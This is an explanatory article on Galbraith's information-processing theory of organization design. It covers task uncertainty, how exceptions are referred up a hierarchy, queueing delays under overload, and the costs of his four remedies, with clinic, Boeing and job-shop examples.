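# Galbraith's information-processing view of organizations: task uncertainty, exceptions and who handles them

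## What are task uncertainty and exceptions?

The information-processing view of organizations is a theory about why companies, hospitals and public agencies are structured as they are. Jay Galbraith (1939–2014), an American management scholar, developed it between 1968 and 1977. He argued that the right structure for an organization depends on how much of its work it can plan in advance. Rules and schedules can guide most of the work if there are few surprises, but when surprises are common, people have to gather facts and make decisions as they work, and they need a structure that lets them do so.

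Galbraith (1968), in *Achieving Integration Through Information Systems*, took one of his cases from John Rockart's study of medical clinics, where patients saw several specialists instead of a single general practitioner. A typical clinic had ten to twelve departments, each with five or six specialists. At one clinic, a central staff of twenty took requests by telephone and mail and used lists of every doctor's free times to book each patient with several doctors in turn. The schedule covered patients who arrived on time, but not what to do with the hour of a patient who never came or where to send a patient whose next doctor had left for an emergency. Such problems arose every day. Doctors averaged fifteen minutes of idle time daily, while patients waited thirty minutes per appointment.

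An exception is a case that arises during the work and that the existing rules, plan or instructions do not cover, or cover wrongly. For example, a schedule may assign a patient to a doctor who is absent. Strong and Miller (1995), in *Exceptions and Exception Handling in Computerized Information Processes*, use the word similarly, for situations that a computer system cannot process correctly. An exception can occur without anyone having made a mistake.

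The border between a covered case and an exception is less sharp than this definition suggests. Suchman (1983) observed staff carrying out an auditing procedure for accounts payable, the bills a company owes. She argued that they had to work out the "definite meaning" of the procedure in each case, using documents, coworkers and clients as well as their knowledge of the written steps. If she is right, a clerk does a little exception handling even on an ordinary invoice. This is compatible with Galbraith's theory, which requires only a difference of degree between cases the worker can settle alone and cases that need a decision or facts from elsewhere.

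As a chemical engineering student in Cincinnati, Galbraith spent part of each year on a General Motors assembly line. He took his doctorate in business at Indiana University in 1966. One of his teachers there, James D. Thompson, was trying out the chapters of *Organizations in Action*, later a classic of the field, on his students. In the summer of 1967 MIT, Galbraith's new employer, sent him to Seattle to study Boeing, and the theory grew out of that project. He then wrote working papers, including *Environmental and technological determinants of organization design* (1968) and, with Milton Lavin, *Information processing as a function of task predictability and interdependence* (1970). His first book, *Designing Complex Organizations*, appeared in 1973, followed by a short article in 1974 and a longer book in 1977, both with the main title *Organization Design*. In 1978 he gave up a tenured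 post at the Wharton School to work as a consultant, and most of his later writing drew on what he saw at client companies.

### Limited attention and divided work

In his 1974 article, *Organization Design*, Galbraith named Herbert Simon's cognitive limits theory as his guiding influence. Simon held that people mean to choose well but can attend to only a few things at a time. They know only some of their options and can work out only some of the consequences. He called this bounded rationality. People therefore rely on rules of thumb and usually stop searching at the first option that is good enough. In the preface to his 1973 book, Galbraith wrote of Simon that he sometimes felt he had "merely rewritten his thinking" in the light of ten more years of evidence.

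The clinic illustrates the limits. Its booking staff had to weigh the free hours of fifty to seventy doctors against the needs of every patient. To keep the best possible schedule, they would have had to redo this after each missed appointment.

When a task is too large for one person, an organization divides it among specialists, who generally do their own part better than a generalist would. Galbraith took from March and Simon's *Organizations* (1958) the idea that designing an organization means balancing the benefits of specialization against the work of coordination. That work grows quickly, because *n* departments form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that might have to consult each other. A clinic with ten departments has 45 such pairs, and one with twelve has 66. Not every pair needs to consult, but each new specialty adds a possible connection to every existing one.

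Organization theorists call such connections interdependence, meaning that how well one subtask turns out depends on what happens in another. Galbraith concluded that nobody can judge the work on a subtask as good or bad in isolation. His 1968 paper gives the example of a dispatcher in a job shop, a factory that makes varied items in small lots. When a machine comes free, the dispatcher picks one of the waiting jobs. He picks a long one, which is a sensible choice given everything he can see from his own department. An hour later a rush order arrives from another department. He has to stop the machine, set it up for the rush order, and then set it up again for the interrupted job. Had he known the order was coming, he could have fitted in a 45-minute job first and saved a set-up. More skill at dispatching would not have helped him, because he lacked a fact that was available elsewhere in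 the same building.

Organizations ordinarily keep subtasks consistent through rules, a hierarchy of managers and agreed goals, all of which work best when someone can foresee the cases that will arise. March and Simon had distinguished coordination by plan, which relies on schedules fixed beforehand, from coordination by feedback, in which people pass on new information as they go. They expected feedback to replace planning as situations became less predictable. Galbraith used this idea as the basis for choosing the form of a whole organization.

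### Uncertainty as a gap

Galbraith's basic proposition in 1974 was that the more uncertain a task is, the more information decision makers have to process while carrying it out to reach a given level of performance. People can plan most of a task if they understand it well before they begin. Otherwise, they learn things during the work that force them to change the allocation of people and money, the schedule and the priorities, and each change requires more information and more decisions. The 1968 paper has an earlier version of the idea, in which schedules decay, and decay faster when the task is more uncertain. A two-week production schedule may be the best possible when a computer calculates it, but absences, machine breakdowns and rejected parts gradually undermine its assumptions.

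Galbraith defined task uncertainty (*U*) as the information a task requires (*R*) minus the information the organization already possesses (*P*), or *U* = *R* − *P*. Daft and Lengel (1986), in *Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design*, quote this definition from his 1977 book, and Zammuto, Griffith and colleagues (2007), in *Information Technology and the Changing Fabric of Organization*, credit the same idea to his 1973 book as well.

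On this definition, uncertainty depends on what the organization already knows as well as on the task. Returning patients and those referred by another doctor come to the clinic with a diagnosis, so the staff know which specialists to book. For a new patient, the staff need the same information but have almost none of it. The building, doctors and procedures are the same in both cases, and the uncertainty differs because *P* differs. One of the clinics was trying to increase *P* before the work began by sending new patients a long questionnaire about their symptoms. Experience can also increase *P*. Galbraith noted that in 1968 the Boeing unit that designed and built the new 747 had a more uncertain task than the unit responsible for the older 707.

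Task uncertainty is the gap between the information a task requires and the information the organization already possesses. Kamal (2009), in a review of the 1977 book, mistakenly describes it as the gap between the information required and the information the organization *processes*. What an organization possesses at the start is fixed before the work begins, so the size of the gap can help explain how much processing follows. If processing were part of the definition, any increase in processing would reduce uncertainty by arithmetic, and uncertainty could not explain the increase.

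Even in Galbraith's own wording, the proposition is close to a truism. If a given level of performance requires *R* and the organization starts with *P*, it must obtain the rest during the work or perform worse. Evidence could more easily contradict the claims he built on it about which forms of organization can handle the information required. *R* and *P* are also hard to measure because they have no natural unit. The studies Galbraith drew on in 1968 used stand-ins for uncertainty, such as the number of new products a firm introduced or the speed at which its market changed. These are reasonable, but a firm might introduce many products that it understands thoroughly.

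According to Kamal's summary of the 1977 book, the information required, *R*, depends on the diversity of the organization's outputs, its division of labour and the level of performance it aims at.

Diversity of outputs is the most obvious of these. A clinic that treated only one complaint could take every patient through the same steps, but one that treats any complaint has to find out which doctors each patient needs and for how long.

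Dividing labour increases the amount of information required even when the output stays the same. A general practitioner who treats a patient from start to finish does not need to know when anyone else is free. If four specialists, a laboratory and an X-ray room share that care, someone has to know each one's schedule, and one doctor running late affects all the appointments that follow.

Raising the performance level can increase the information a task requires, even if the product stays the same. Boeing, for example, allowed spare time in its schedules while it was introducing the 707 and 727. Each department could make most of its decisions from what it knew locally, as long as it met its due dates. After 1964 airlines wanted jets in quantity, and each delay meant fewer sales, so Boeing cut the spare time. A late part that would once have used up a few idle days could now hold up the next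 department, and departments had to know much more about one another's progress.

Management has some influence over all of these factors, so an organization can narrow the gap between the information it needs and the information it has by making its task less demanding or by gathering more information. Each of Galbraith's four remedies for an overloaded hierarchy takes one of these two approaches.

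### The number of exceptions and their difficulty

*U* is a single quantity, so it doesn't separate how many exceptions a kind of work produces from how easily people can analyse them, which matters when someone has to decide an exception. The sociologist Charles Perrow had drawn this distinction in 1967, in *A Framework for the Comparative Analysis of Organizations*. Exceptions are analysable when people can follow a known, objective procedure to an answer. Otherwise, people rely on judgement and experience. Combining the two dimensions gives four kinds of work, and Daft and Lengel proposed a way of handling information for each.

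| | Few exceptions | Many exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to analyse** | Routine work: rules and standard procedures | Engineering work: databases, plans, statistical reports |
| **Hard to analyse** | Craft work: experience and an occasional conversation | Nonroutine work: frequent meetings, many of them unscheduled |

A missed appointment at the clinic is common and easy to analyse. Anybody with an up-to-date list can fill the hour, and a simple rule (take the next patient waiting) would handle most of these cases without a decision from anyone. A patient whose symptoms suit no department may be rare, but the case needs a doctor's judgement, which a better list can't replace. A hundred missed appointments can overwhelm an office that could handle a puzzling patient every week. The number of exceptions mainly affects how many decisions have to be made, while their difficulty mainly affects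 who is able to make them. According to Zammuto and colleagues' summary, Perrow expected both to affect where discretion and power lie in an organization.

Daft and Lengel raised a related objection to defining uncertainty as missing information. The definition assumes that people know what to ask and that an answer exists, as in the game of twenty questions. Some problems at work are like that. If more clerks than usual are resigning, managers can survey them about their reasons. But if managers are deciding whether to buy a certain company, no amount of data will show for sure that the purchase would fit, and they may disagree about what it is meant to achieve. Daft and Lengel call this condition equivocality, or ambiguity, meaning that a situation has several conflicting interpretations. New data may add to the confusion. People resolve equivocality by talking until they share a view of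 what the problem is.

This limits Galbraith's definition but does not overturn it. Many exceptions in clinics and factories can be resolved with a fact that somebody else has, and his definition describes these well. When an exception is ambiguous, sending more information to a manager may achieve little, and who decides it may matter more than how much that person knows.

The same reasoning applies outside conventional companies, including to crowd work and AI agents. In crowd work, a requester, the person who commissions and pays for the job, splits it into small tasks and offers them online to people who mostly never meet. The tasks often form a workflow, a sequence of steps and handoffs fixed before the work begins. For example, one person writes a caption for a photograph and another corrects it. In recursive delegation, an AI agent splits a task and assigns the parts to other agents,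 called subagents, which may split their parts again, forming a tree of tasks. In both cases, those doing the work see little beyond their own piece and follow instructions written before anyone knew what would turn up. A crowd worker who opens a photograph too blurred to describe, or a subagent whose instructions refer to a file that does not exist, is in much the same position as the clinic's staff with an absent doctor, but without a booking office to call.

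## Why do exceptions go up the hierarchy, and when does it overload?

According to Galbraith's *Organization Design*, an organization adds rules, hierarchy and goals in that order as its work becomes less predictable, and it keeps each one when it adds the next.

### Rules, hierarchy and goals

A rule fixes in advance what someone will do when a certain case arises, which mainly reduces the need to communicate. Suppose a clinic's laboratory always returns blood results by noon, and its doctors see those patients only in the afternoon. The doctors have the results when they need them, without anyone making a call or deciding anything on the day.

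A rule works only if someone foresaw the case. In 1967 Thompson, Galbraith's teacher, expected units in stable surroundings to rely on rules (Nickols, *The Propositions of James D. Thompson*, 2019). If conditions varied within a known range, a unit could prepare several sets of rules. If the variation was large or unpredictable, people had to watch events and plan their responses, which he thought called for local units. Writing more rules soon becomes impractical. Ten conditions that may or may not hold, such as a doctor being away or an X-ray machine being out of order, combine in 1,024 ways. One rule can often cover many combinations, but somebody has to work out which. Rules also go out of date, and a worker who follows an outdated schedule may do the wrong thing without noticing anything unusual.

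When the rules don't cover a case, the worker refers it to a manager, who decides it and sends the decision back down. Rules still cover ordinary cases, so the manager spends time only on the unusual ones. Hierarchy also reduces the number of lines of communication. The twelve departments of a large clinic form 66 pairs, but they need only twelve lines if each refers its exceptions to one manager. When the same exception keeps coming back, the manager can turn the decision into a rule. This arrangement depends on exceptions being fairly rare. As uncertainty grows, more of them reach the manager and fewer resemble earlier ones, and the people waiting for answers either stop work or guess.

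When exceptions overload the hierarchy, an organization can let workers decide more for themselves. Their separate decisions may be inconsistent, so managers set each group a goal, such as a due date or a budget, and let the group decide how to meet it. Galbraith described due dates used this way at Boeing. A department that lost a day to a broken machine could rearrange its own jobs without telling anyone else, as long as it met its due date.

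Goals fail when a group cannot meet its target or when events make the target wrong. If designers found that a wing had to be heavier than planned, the groups working on the body and the tail might need new targets too, and a manager would have to set them. This happens more often when the task is more uncertain, and exceptions that goals had kept at a lower level start going up the hierarchy again.

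### The lowest level that sees every affected unit

In Galbraith's scheme, an exception goes up to the first manager responsible for all the units it affects. His job-shop dispatcher, who started a long job an hour before a rush order arrived from another department, shows why. The dispatcher's foreman would have known no more about that order than he did. The first manager who could weigh the two jobs against each other was the one who oversaw both departments. Sending the decision up to the head of the factory would have added no relevant facts and would have taken up the time of someone who receives exceptions from the whole plant. The foreman can, however, handle a fault that delays only the dispatcher's own jobs.

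Herbert Simon (1946) described a drawback of this arrangement in *The Proverbs of Administration*. If each manager has only a few subordinates, a large organization needs many levels. Two people in different branches then have to carry a shared problem upward "until a common superior is found", and the decision comes back down through the same levels as orders. Thompson's propositions include a way to shorten this path. Where groups depend on each other in both directions and cannot form a single group, he expected organizations to link them in a larger group that is as local as possible, so that their common superior is near them in the hierarchy.

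The scheme assumes that whoever refers a case can tell which units it affects. The dispatcher could not, because his choice looked routine and he had no reason to ask anyone. Upward referral therefore cannot resolve exceptions that nobody notices. It also requires the common superior to have recent facts from each unit. A manager responsible for two departments who relies on last week's reports may know too little about the current state of either.

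### A wider view, greater knowledge or the authority to decide

People refer cases upward for different reasons, which are easy to confuse because one manager often satisfies them all. Simon's *Administrative Behavior* similarly distinguishes three uses of authority in organizations: to coordinate activity, to obtain expertise in decisions and to enforce responsibility.

The dispatcher needed to know about the jobs in both departments. A superior could have provided that information, but so could any clerk with an up-to-date list.

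A doctor who cannot explain a patient's symptoms needs greater knowledge. Simon thought that organizations used authority largely to have each decision made by whoever could make it most expertly. In his example, a fireman's officers decide whether he uses a two-inch hose or an extinguisher. But the expert is not always higher in the hierarchy. Simon also described an accountant in a school department who reports to an educator, while the specialists in accounts work in the finance department. If the accountant refers a difficult entry to his boss, it goes to someone who probably understands it less well than he does. The economist Luis Garicano later built a model of hierarchy based only on the search for greater knowledge.

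A worker may also have all the facts and the skill to judge them, yet lack the authority to decide. A clinic receptionist might see that waiving a fee would be reasonable and still need permission. By Simon's definition, a subordinate accepts authority when he lets another person's decision guide what he does, whatever he thinks of its merits. *On the Design of Hierarchies* (1999) starts with a firm's owners, who have the final say over everything but too little time to use it. They delegate to subordinates, who are also short of time and delegate in turn. A worker has to send any case outside his delegated authority back up, however simple it is.

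The person with the authority to decide may lack some of the relevant knowledge. Simon considered a city training officer who gives professional guidance to the police department's training officer but has no formal command over him. If the city's officer and the police chief disagree, the chief prevails because he is in the line of command. The decision then reflects what the chief knows about policing and may ignore what the city's officer knows about training. A rule for settling such conflicts can still be useful. Simon thought the old principle that everyone should have only one boss was easiest to defend in a narrow form, in which a subordinate who receives conflicting orders should know which single person to obey.

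The way to prevent a referral depends on its cause. The dispatcher needed a fact from next door, the doctor needed more training or a colleague's help, and the receptionist needed standing permission to waive small fees. Thompson also proposed that people try to avoid using discretion when they doubt they understand the problem well enough or think a mistake would be serious. A nervous worker may refer a case that he had the information, skill and permission to settle, and it takes as much of the manager's time as any other.

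### When the hierarchy overloads

Suppose 40 workers each do 10 tasks a day, or 400 in all. One manager has 8 hours a day for exceptions and needs 30 minutes for each, so she can decide 16 a day. If 2% of tasks produce an exception, she receives 8 a day, which take 4 hours. If the rate rises to 5%, she receives 20, which would take 10 hours. She can decide only 16, so the backlog grows by 4 a day. After a five-day week, 20 exceptions are waiting, more than a full day's work, and each new one must wait until those are decided.

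The manager reaches her limit at an exception rate of 4%, when the workers are still completing 96% of their tasks without help. The limit depends equally on the number of tasks and the time each decision takes. At the original 2%, doubling the workforce to eighty would fill her day, and so would exceptions that took an hour each. Few managers can give all their time to exceptions. If she had only 4 hours a day for them, a 2% rate would fill those hours.

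Long delays set in before the limit. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a simple formula for them, which appears in lecture notes from Babeș-Bolyai University:

*average time to a decision = handling time / (1 − share of capacity used)*

The result includes both waiting and handling time. At 2%, the manager uses half her capacity, so the average is 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) = 1 hour. At 90% use, the average is 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5 hours, of which 4.5 are spent waiting.

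| Exception rate | Exceptions a day | Hours of work | Capacity used | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 | 4 | 50% | 1 hour |
| 3% | 12 | 6 | 75% | 2 hours |
| 3.6% | 14.4 | 7.2 | 90% | 5 hours |
| 3.8% | 15.2 | 7.6 | 95% | 10 hours |
| 5% | 20 | 10 | 125% | grows without limit |

These are working hours, so at 10 hours, an exception raised on Monday morning typically gets an answer on Tuesday. Going from 2% to 3% adds one hour, while going from 3.6% to 3.8% adds five.

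Exceptions can wait even when the manager has spare capacity, because they come at irregular times and take varying amounts of work. When the manager is busy 90% of the time, an exception arrives every 33 minutes on average. If exceptions came exactly 33 minutes apart and each took exactly 30 minutes, none would wait. In practice, the manager sometimes has nothing to decide and sometimes gets three cases at once, and she can't save idle time for busy periods. A course text from Eindhoven University of Technology uses the same kind of queue to show the "sometimes devastating consequences of randomness".

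The formula assumes that one manager handles cases one at a time, in order of arrival. Exceptions arise independently, at random moments but at a steady average rate. Handling times follow an exponential distribution, with many short cases and a few very long ones. The formula also assumes that nobody gives up waiting, that the line can be any length, and that the manager has some spare capacity. It gives a long-run average.

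Real offices don't fit these assumptions exactly, so delays can be shorter or longer. If every exception took exactly 30 minutes but still arrived at random, the average at 90% use would fall from 5 hours to 2 hours 45 minutes. But exceptions often come in bursts, as when one broken machine disrupts a dozen jobs, and bursts lengthen the wait. Late decisions can also cause new exceptions, because the rest of a dispatcher's schedule goes further out of date while he waits to hear which job goes first. The formula leaves this out, so it probably understates how quickly delays grow near the limit.

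It also describes only one manager. Lederer, in *Economics of Information Processing in Operations Organizations*, used the same kind of queue for every department in a hierarchy and added up the delays from bottom to top. An exception that passes through three managers like the one in the illustration takes an average of 3 hours when each is 50% busy, and 15 hours when each is 90% busy. In Lederer's model, the upper levels of the lowest-cost hierarchy are less busy than the lower ones, because extra capacity near the top shortens more of the delays. This assumes that capacity costs the same at every level, and the pattern reverses if pay rises steeply with rank.

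Simon used a small health department to show how hard it is to choose the number of levels. One proposal was to place some of the staff under a medical officer, a chief inspector and a head nurse. The argument was that the department's troubles arose because all eleven employees reported directly to the health officer, who had to attend to details such as treatments at a clinic. A rival proposal was to abolish the posts of chief inspector and head nurse, on the grounds that an unnecessary level of supervisors caused slow approvals and repeated reviews. Simon complained that accepted principles of administration supported both proposals and gave no means of deciding between them. *Queues and Hierarchies* (2001) treats a similar choice as a trade-off. A hierarchy can save money by giving most tasks to less skilled workers, but it may delay the tasks that have to pass through several layers.

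Whether an assistant helps depends on how many exceptions the assistant can settle. Suppose the manager in the illustration is 90% busy and appoints an assistant, who handles every exception first and spends an average of 10 minutes on each. If the assistant can settle half of them, those cases take about 14 minutes. The other half go on to the manager, who is now only 45% busy, and take about 69 minutes in all, compared with 5 hours before. If the assistant can settle none, because every case needs the manager's wider view or authority, the new level adds about 14 minutes to each decision and the manager is as busy as before.

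## What are Galbraith's four remedies, and what does each cost?

Appointing an assistant is one way to relieve an overloaded manager. More generally, an organization can reduce the information people have to process during the work or increase the amount they can process. *Organization Design* describes two remedies of each kind.

Slack and self-contained units reduce the amount of information an organization needs. That amount depends on the level of performance the organization aims for, the diversity of its outputs and its division of labour. Slack lowers the level of performance. Self-contained units narrow the range of outputs each group handles, and they usually reduce the division of labour too. Vertical information systems and lateral relations change none of these factors, but help people handle the information required. A vertical information system carries more facts up to the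 manager who decides. A lateral relation lets people who already have the facts decide together, without the manager.

The manager in the overload example receives 20 exceptions a day, which take 10 hours to handle, but she has only 8 hours. Any of the four remedies could bring her workload back within 8 hours, though other people would bear most of the burden.

### Slack

Suppose a part needs two days in a factory's cutting department, and the welders expect it on the third. If a saw breaks and the part is a day late, somebody has to reschedule the welders. If the welders expect it on the fifth day instead, the same breakdown affects nobody outside the cutting department, and nobody refers it upward. Slack also simplifies the exceptions that remain. A delay of four days still disturbs the welders, but if they have spare time of their own, it may not affect the painters after them.

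Galbraith's example in *Organization Design* was the delivery time a job shop quotes. Job shops promise dates far enough ahead to keep scheduling manageable. They all face the same difficulty, so similar delivery times become standard across the industry. A customer who asks a competitor gets much the same answer, and probably can't tell how much of the wait is for cutting metal and how much is for making the schedule easier to work out.

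An organization that wants slack has to choose what to relax and by how much. It can extend delivery dates, raise budgets, keep stock between departments, leave machines idle part of the time or accept a product that performs a little worse. In the overload example, slack that cuts the exception rate from 5% to 2% leaves the manager with 8 exceptions a day, or 4 hours of work. Each further addition of slack generally removes fewer exceptions. If each extra day of delivery time halved the number of exceptions, the first day would remove 10 of the 20, the second 5 and the third only 2 or 3. Yet each of those days would delay every customer by a full day, including those whose jobs would have gone smoothly anyway, and would leave another 400 tasks, a full day's output, unfinished in the building at any time.

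The slack an organization relies on can come from people outside it. In his 1968 paper, Galbraith described a rural clinic that did no scheduling in advance. A doctor examined each new patient and then sent them to the specialists they needed. Patients waited in line at each department, so the doctors always had someone to see. The patients' time served as the slack. They put up with the waiting because they treated the trip almost as a holiday and nearby hotels were cheap. Patients at a clinic in a large city had other things to do and disliked waiting, so that clinic could not use the same remedy. Because the rural clinic did not pay for the hours its patients spent waiting, this slack would seem less expensive to a manager than to the patients.

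### Self-contained units

Most large organizations group people by skill, with engineers in one department and salespeople in another. An organization creates self-contained units by grouping people around an output instead, such as a product, a region or a type of client, and giving each group most of the resources it needs.

*Organization Design* illustrates this with a professional firm that serves three groups of clients, each of which needs about a third of a computer programmer's time. If the firm is organized by skill, it hires one programmer to share among the groups. Somebody then has to decide whose work comes first when two groups want him on the same day. If the firm divides into three units, none has enough work for a programmer, so the other professionals write their own programs, probably more slowly and less well. But nobody has to schedule a shared programmer, so the exceptions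 caused by his schedule disappear.

Other exceptions still occur but go up fewer levels of the hierarchy. An engineer and a salesperson in separate departments may have no shared manager below the head of the firm, but if both work in the unit for hospital clients, the head of that unit manages both.

If units settle half of their own exceptions, the manager in the overload example receives 10 a day, which take 5 hours to decide. People inside the units have to decide the other 10. If the 40 workers form four units and each decision still takes 30 minutes, these decisions take an average of 75 minutes a day in each unit, and the people making them may also have other work.

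The main drawback of self-contained units is that they lose specialization. If the firm in Galbraith's example wanted to keep expert programming in every unit, it would have to hire three programmers and leave each of them idle two-thirds of the time. Similarly, three units might need three small computers where the undivided firm could share a large one. Organizations therefore rarely make their units completely self-contained. One company might place eight of its fifteen functions inside its product divisions, and another twelve. Accounting, finance and legal work usually stay at the centre. The designer has to choose both the basis for the units and how many functions to put in them.

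Boeing considered this remedy when it could no longer leave spare time in its airliner schedules. It would have formed units for the tail, the wing and the body, each responsible for its own section from design to testing. According to Galbraith, this would have replaced one large scheduling problem with several smaller ones, as subcontracting large pieces of an aircraft does. Boeing kept its specialized departments because it judged that their finer division of labour and fuller use of staff outweighed the work of coordinating them.

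Some later evidence suggests that many organizations were willing to give up specialization. Economic theories had implied that better communication technology would make jobs more specialized, since it makes specialists easier to coordinate. *Adaptive Organizations* cites a growing body of studies and anecdotes that instead described a move towards broader jobs, more teamwork and more intensive communication. It explains this trend with a model that assumes organizations also want to adapt to events, which can justify less specialization. The model was designed to account for the trend, so the trend cannot also serve as a test of it.

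### Vertical information systems

An organization that wants to keep both its specialists and its delivery dates can invest in systems that get information to its managers. In 1968 Galbraith classified these systems by how widely they collect facts and how often they update them.

| | Facts from one department | Facts from every department |
|---|---|---|
| **Updated at intervals** | A warehouse clerk | A computer that schedules the whole factory every two weeks |
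| **Updated as events happen** | A job-shop dispatcher | An airline's reservation system |

The dispatcher lacks facts from other departments, and the two-week schedule goes out of date. An airline reservation system such as American Airlines' SABRE avoids both problems by recording each booking as it happens and making the whole record available for the next booking. Galbraith called this arrangement perfect in theory and very costly.

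*Organization Design* treats how often to update as a question of when to make a new plan. Managers can adjust the existing plan after each exception, but after enough exceptions it is easier to start again. Suppose that a new schedule takes 12 hours of clerks' time. It produces two exceptions on its first day, four on its second and so on, each of which takes half an hour to decide. If the organization makes a new schedule every day, planning and exceptions together take 13 hours a day. If it does so every ten working days, they take an average of 6.7 hours a day. The best interval is five days, at 5.4 hours a day. If the task becomes more uncertain and exceptions accumulate twice as fast, the best interval falls to three or four days. If a computer cuts the planning work to 2 hours, it falls to two days, even if task uncertainty stays at its original level.

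More frequent reports can overwhelm the people who read them. Galbraith's answer was partly a formal reporting language, which conveys more information in the same number of symbols. Accounting is the most familiar example. Instead of writing a paragraph about a delayed job, a foreman might enter the job's number, the days lost and a code for the cause. A manager can read fifty such entries in the time it takes to read a few paragraphs, and a computer can sort them. However, a code for "material fault" omits the foreman's suspicion that a new supplier's steel cracks in cold weather. Galbraith therefore thought this remedy suited information that people could count and standardize. If the facts were ambiguous, it might be easier to move the decision down to the people who knew them.

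Managers may also need help making the decisions, from assistants, computers or both. Galbraith cited research in which people and computers did better together than separately. Computers handled the parts of a problem that a fixed procedure could solve, and people used judgement on the rest. If such a system cuts the average decision in the overload example from 30 minutes to 20, the 20 exceptions take 6.7 hours instead of 10.

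The cost is the staff and equipment. The city clinic replaced its periodic schedule with a continuously updated system, which cost about $75,000 more a year. Its doctors had each been idle for an average of fifteen minutes a day. If the clinic had sixty doctors, a typical number, that came to 15 hours a day, or 3,750 hours over 250 working days. If the system had eliminated all of that idle time, the clinic would have paid $20 for each hour recovered, and patients would also have waited less. Galbraith reported the cost but not how much idle time the system saved.

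Boeing chose this remedy for the 747. Its planners used a scheduling model similar to PERT, a method that maps a project's tasks and shows which must be finished before others can start. The model gave a central office far more detail about each department's progress. Boeing judged this cheaper than breaking up its departments. It may have been right, but Galbraith gave no figures for the cost of either option.

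### Lateral relations

Lateral relations move decisions down to where the information is, without reorganizing everyone into self-contained units. *Organization Design* sets out seven forms, and an organization adds the later ones as its work becomes more uncertain:

1. **Direct contact.** A foreman who has a problem on the shop floor calls the design engineer, and they agree on a solution.
2. **Liaison role.** When two departments contact each other very often, one person takes over the communication between them.
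3. **Task force.** If a problem involves seven or eight departments, each sends a representative to a temporary group, which breaks up once it has found a solution.
4. **Team.** If similar problems keep arising, the group becomes permanent.
5. **Integrating role.** When no member is the obvious leader, the organization appoints someone, often with the title of product or project manager, to help the group reach decisions. The other members do not report to this person, who has to rely on expertise and persuasion.
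6. **Managerial linking role.** If persuasion is too weak, the integrator gets formal power over money. This may begin with the right to approve the departments' budgets and end with a budget of the integrator's own, which pays for the departments' services.
7. **Matrix organization.** Some employees have two bosses, such as the head of engineering and the manager of a particular aircraft.

The early forms add ways for people to exchange facts, and the later ones mostly add power. Without that power, an integrator who knows that the wing designers are about to delay everyone else can do little if the designers refuse to listen.

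Direct contact is the easiest form to set up, but it still takes time. If it settles 8 of the 20 exceptions in the overload example, the manager has 12 left, which take 6 hours. Each of those 8 exceptions occupies two other people for 30 minutes, so they spend 8 person-hours to save the manager 4. This can still make sense because the work is waiting on her. It would also save working time overall if the two people needed less than 15 minutes per exception, which they might well manage since they don't have to explain the background to anyone else. A task force takes more time, since an hour's meeting of eight representatives uses 8 person-hours on a single problem.

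For evidence on the cost, Galbraith used a study of companies in three industries by Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch of Harvard Business School, published as *Organization and Environment* (1967). *Organization Design* compares the most successful firm from each industry. The plastics firm introduced new products fastest and the container firm slowest, with the food firm in between. Integrators made up 22% of managers in the plastics firm, 17% in the food firm and 0% in the container firm. The container firm did well without them, using rules, hierarchy, plans and direct contact.

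The order of the three firms fits the theory, but firms in different industries differ in many ways besides uncertainty. All three firms were successful, so the comparison cannot show whether a plastics firm with fewer integrators would have done worse. The percentages also leave out the time other managers spend in meetings and on the telephone, which is a large part of the cost.

Galbraith also noted that departments working on the same product, such as engineering and manufacturing on the 747, can differ in how uncertain their tasks are. Drawing on Lawrence and Lorsch, he argued that these differences give departments different outlooks, which makes joint problems harder to solve. Lateral relations can therefore take the most effort between the departments that need them most.

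They also blur authority and responsibility, according to Kamal's review of the 1977 book. An employee in a matrix may receive conflicting orders from two bosses, and Simon's narrow version of the old principle, that everyone should know which single person to obey when orders conflict, no longer resolves the conflict. Galbraith's solution was responsibility charting, in which managers write down each person's part in each kind of decision. As with any set of rules, exceptions can still arise, because the chart covers only the cases that somebody thought to include.

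### Choosing among them

Galbraith expected an organization to choose the remedy or combination of remedies that cost least in its circumstances. The overload example shows why the manager's remaining workload is only part of that comparison. The table uses the same formula for delay as before, and its last column shows how much work would have to grow to overload the manager again.

| Remedy | Manager's hours a day | Average time to a decision | Growth before overload returns | Main cost |
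|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 4 | 1 hour | 100% | Customers wait longer |
| Self-contained units | 5 | 1 hour 20 minutes | 60% | Less specialization |
| Vertical information system | 6.7 | 2 hours | 20% | Staff and equipment |
| Direct contact | 6 | 2 hours | 33% | 8 person-hours a day |

The ranking depends on the numbers chosen for the example, and a better computer or a smaller amount of slack would change it. In real cases too, the costs are in different units and fall on different people. If a manager has to pay for a computer out of her own budget, while customers bear the cost of late delivery, she has a reason to prefer slack even when the computer would cost less overall.

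Remedies can also be combined. If direct contact settled 8 exceptions and a system cut the rest to 20 minutes each, the manager would have 4 hours of work, as few as with slack, and no customer would wait longer for delivery. Kamal reports that Galbraith illustrates this in the 1977 book with a restaurant to which he applied several of the remedies. Kamal also notes Galbraith's warning that each change can bring its own problems and needs analysis first.

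The clinics show how circumstances affect the choice. Both had the same medical technology and much the same uncertainty about new patients, but the rural clinic relied on waiting lines and the city clinic on a computer. Galbraith considered both effective and concluded that there was no single best information system. He did not compare the clinics' finances or how well their patients did, so the cases are better evidence that both arrangements can work than that they work equally well.

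### Are there only four?

*Organization Design* presents the four remedies as a complete set, so an organization that faces more uncertainty has to adopt at least one of them. Galbraith offered this as a hypothesis, and his account of where the need for information comes from gives it some support. If the need depends only on performance, diversity of outputs and division of labour, then slack and self-contained units together cover every way to reduce it. The organization can instead increase its capacity to process information, either by bringing the information to the decision maker or by moving the decision to where the information is.

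Galbraith assumed in his argument that an organization cannot change how uncertain its surroundings are. At the end of the same article, he acknowledged that there was probably a "fifth strategy", acting on the environment. For example, a factory with unreliable deliveries could sign a long-term contract with its supplier without changing its own structure. Such moves also have costs, which he thought managers should weigh against those of the other four strategies.

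The 1977 book gives this strategy two chapters. According to Kamal, Galbraith divided it into independent strategies, cooperative strategies and strategic manoeuvring. Broadly, an organization can try to influence its surroundings alone, make agreements with others, or move into a different line of business. His main example was production smoothing, the problem of serving fluctuating demand. *Solving Production Smoothing Problems* (Galbraith, 1969) described it as a balance between using capacity fully and keeping customers waiting or holding stock. The usual approach was to calculate the best balance for a given set of costs. Galbraith instead collected ways organizations had lowered those costs before calculating the balance.

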